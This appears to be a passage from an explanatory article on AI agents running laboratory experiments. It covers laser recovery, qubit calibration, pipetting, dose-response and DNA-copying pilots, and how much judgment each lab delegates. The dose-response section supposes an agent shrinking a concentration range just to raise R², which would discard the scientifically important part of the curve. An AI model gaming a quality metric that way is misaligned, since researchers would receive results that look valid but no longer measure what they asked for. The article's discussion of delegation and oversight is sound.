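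A harder experiment took 43 messages. The agent had to show that atoms on a triangular grid formed a particular pattern, with one atom in three excited. It chose two quantities to measure, but one of them, the average magnetization, could not identify the pattern because its value is the same when a third of the atoms are excited at random. The software ran without errors and the data looked reasonable, so only someone who knew the physics could see the problem.

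In a third project, the agent used the computer to colour graphs so that connected points had different colours. Atoms represented the points, and the Rydberg interaction was supposed to prevent two connected atoms from being excited together. Many connected atoms appeared to be excited together because the software listed the atoms in one order and their results in another, and so assigned results to the wrong atoms. The agent attributed the problem to a physical fault in the interaction. The researchers found the ordering error by tracing the raw results back to the graph.

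Both mistakes could go undetected in Pasqal's simulations. A simulation can predict the average magnetization, but it can't show whether that average answers the scientific question. QuEra's engineers avoided this problem by defining success themselves.

### Bubbles, plates and DNA

The biology laboratories that tested MHS faced problems that don't arise in laser recovery. At the drug company Genentech, Claude had to choose how fast a robot should pipette two liquids, with an expert's transfer on the same plate serving as the standard. It chose 140 microlitres a second for water and 10 for a thicker protein solution, and Genentech's experts considered both speeds reasonable. The remaining error was about 11 times larger for the protein solution than for water, according to noze's summary of the figures.

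Claude recovered by itself when the robot failed to pick up a pipette tip or detect a liquid. But when bubbles caused an error, it tried again in the same well with different settings, which stirred the liquid and made more bubbles. Researchers had to explain that the problem was physical and that the robot should move to a clean well and mix less. Claude did so for the rest of the run, and the advice became part of reusable instructions for handling liquids.

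Retrying is a good strategy only if a failed attempt leaves the next one just as likely to succeed. It can work for a laser but fail with a liquid, because a failed attempt can add bubbles to the liquid. Suppose, for illustration, that every attempt has a 50% chance of success. At least one of ten attempts will then succeed 99.9% of the time. If the first attempt has a 50% chance but each failure halves the next one's chance, even an unlimited number of attempts will produce a success only 71% of the time.

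Carnegie Mellon's agent ran a dose-response experiment, which measures how an effect changes with concentration, using a coloured dye in place of a drug. On the first plate, the readings levelled off at the highest concentrations, and the fitted curve had an R² below 0.9. R² is the share of the variation in the data that a curve explains, so 1 is a perfect fit. The agent rejected the result, discarded the plate and ran a new one with the top concentration cut from 200 to 100 micrograms per millilitre. The second curve was better, and the agent accepted it without asking anyone.

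Lowering the range was sensible for a dye, where the levelling-off made the curve hard to fit. A drug's response may level off because the drug has reached its maximum effect, which can be something the experiment is meant to measure. An agent that lowered the range just to improve R² could then remove the most important part of the curve. The demonstration doesn't show whether the agent would make this distinction.

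At the University of Washington, an agent monitored a reaction that copies DNA through repeated heating and cooling. It tracked the rising DNA signal and asked a researcher whether to stop or continue. If the researcher chose to stop, the agent halted the reaction and set the machine to hold at 4 °C. Anthropic says the agent halted the procedure at the right moment but leaves out the researcher's decision, which *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* reports.

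### Why laser recovery suited an agent

These cases differ in what software can control, how easily it can measure success, what happens after an error, and who makes the decisions.

| Task | Control by software | Automatic check of success | After an error | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuEra, laser recovery | Filter, etalon, piezo and feedback | Cavity signal and wavelength | Try again in seconds | The program, using the engineers' definition of success |
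| MIT, fixed-frequency qubits | Nearly everything once the chip is cold | Usually a clear peak or curve | Measure again | The agent, with some help |
| MIT, tunable qubit | Nearly everything once the chip is cold | Unreliable with faint signals | Measure again, if someone notices | The agent, with frequent correction |
| Duke, ion calibration | Most settings, but not beam alignment | Quality of the fit | Usually measure again, but lost ions need reloading | The agent within limits, a person for sensitive actions |
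| Pasqal, experiments | Everything a cloud user needs | Only if the chosen quantity is right | Run again | A researcher, with the agent doing the engineering |
| Genentech, pipetting | Liquid handler, arm and reader | Comparison with an expert's transfer | Bubbles may remain or get worse | The agent, with correction |
| Carnegie Mellon, dose-response | All the instruments involved | Quality of the fit | Use a new plate | The agent |
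| Washington, DNA copying | Heating and cooling | The curve, as the agent interprets it | Copying can't be reversed | A researcher |

Laser recovery is unusually favourable on the first three points. Software can move all the parts needed to correct a mode hop, two instruments can confirm the result, and a failed attempt usually wastes only a few seconds.

How much software can control depends on how a laboratory has built its equipment. The Duke team counts relocking a laser among the physical actions that people had to perform, but QuEra has automated that job. Duke's agent couldn't realign a beam because no motor could move it. With motorized mirrors and a suitable sensor, an agent could do some of that work.

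A description of an autonomous experiment can also omit manual steps. Tetsuwan Scientific, another early user of MHS, had a system that detected bubbles in a tube and arranged for a centrifuge to remove them. According to *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, the system asked a person over Slack to carry the sample to the centrifuge and back.

Measuring success quickly gives an agent more chances to learn. QuEra's testbed could provide thousands of results in a night. MIT's overnight run produced 200 measurements in 12 hours, or one every 3.6 minutes. More agents wouldn't have made the run much faster, because the measurements had to be made one at a time.

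Results from biology often take much longer. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that 22% to 35% of Claude's protein designs bound to their targets. That is better than usual, but most designs still failed, and only testing can identify the ones that bind. Zihao Song, who ran the Washington project, estimates that designing a protein can cost about one cent, while testing it costs about $100 and takes a week of labour.

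A quick measurement helps an agent only if it measures the right thing. Tetsuwan tested 9,143 dispensed drops and portions of liquid to learn how precisely its robot pipetted, and found that about a third of the variation came from evaporation at the edges of the plates. An agent trying to reduce that variation could have spent a long time adjusting the pipette without fixing the part caused by evaporation. QuEra's recovery program has a simpler target, because the correct wavelength is the same however the laser reaches it.

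Being able to undo an error matters most when the error is hard to detect. MIT can repeat a bad calibration, but later measurements may already depend on it, and finding the cause may mean going back dozens of steps. A pipetting error can use up an irreplaceable sample. In QuEra's test, by contrast, the laser was locked again before each new trial, so one failed recovery didn't affect the next.

By these standards, an agent is less suited to diagnosing a damaged part, working with a rare sample, or interpreting an unexpected signal from a new device. It can still help with these tasks by collecting data or suggesting a test, as Pasqal's agent did. Most of the published cases come from companies that sell the models or the machines, and each laboratory chose what to try, so the cases don't give a fair estimate of how often agents would succeed in laboratory work generally.

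### How much judgment to delegate

The Carnegie Mellon and Washington systems both ran under MHS, but Carnegie Mellon let its agent repeat an experiment, while Washington kept the decision to stop a reaction for itself. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* divides the decision to repeat an experiment into three permissions: to judge whether a result is good enough, to use a fresh plate, and to change the concentrations. A laboratory could grant the first two and require approval for the third, because a new range of concentrations changes what the experiment measures.

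Keeping a person in charge works only if that person can answer in time. QuEra's testbed could sit paused all night and lose only time. A DNA reaction may not be able to wait, so the laboratory has to decide what the agent should do if nobody replies. At Pasqal, the person's expertise mattered more than a quick answer, because someone who approved every plausible result would not have caught the wrong quantity.

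Recovery needs very little scientific judgment once engineers have defined success. The laser's target stays the same after a failed attempt, and the program never has to decide whether the customer's experiment is worth running.

### Fixed programs and agents that stay in control

QuEra's recovery work ended with a fixed program that runs without the agent, but not every MHS pilot did, although noze sees that pattern in all of them. Carnegie Mellon's agent judged the curve during the experiment, and Washington's watched the reaction as it happened. Genentech's reusable instructions are in between, because they preserve what the agent learned but an agent still has to apply them.

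A fixed program makes sense when the same kinds of problem keep coming up and the readings are enough to decide what to do. Even Carnegie Mellon's decision could become a simple rule: if the highest readings level off and R² is below 0.9, halve the top concentration and repeat once. An agent would be more useful if the poor curve had a cause the rule didn't cover, such as a bubble in one well.

An agent has more to do on a new chip, because small manufacturing differences make each qubit behave differently. MIT still used a fixed program for the repetitive part of the work. After the agent calibrated the tunable qubit at one magnetic field, the laboratory's program stepped through other field values overnight, adjusting the measurements and skipping points that failed. The agent monitored the 12-hour run and then investigated a few of the failures by itself.

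QuEra could divide the work on a live machine in a similar way. The fixed program would carry out every recovery, and an agent would later study the logs of those that failed. This analysis could take hours without delaying a recovery, and a laser specialist would have time to review the agent's suggestions before anyone changed the program on a customer's machine.
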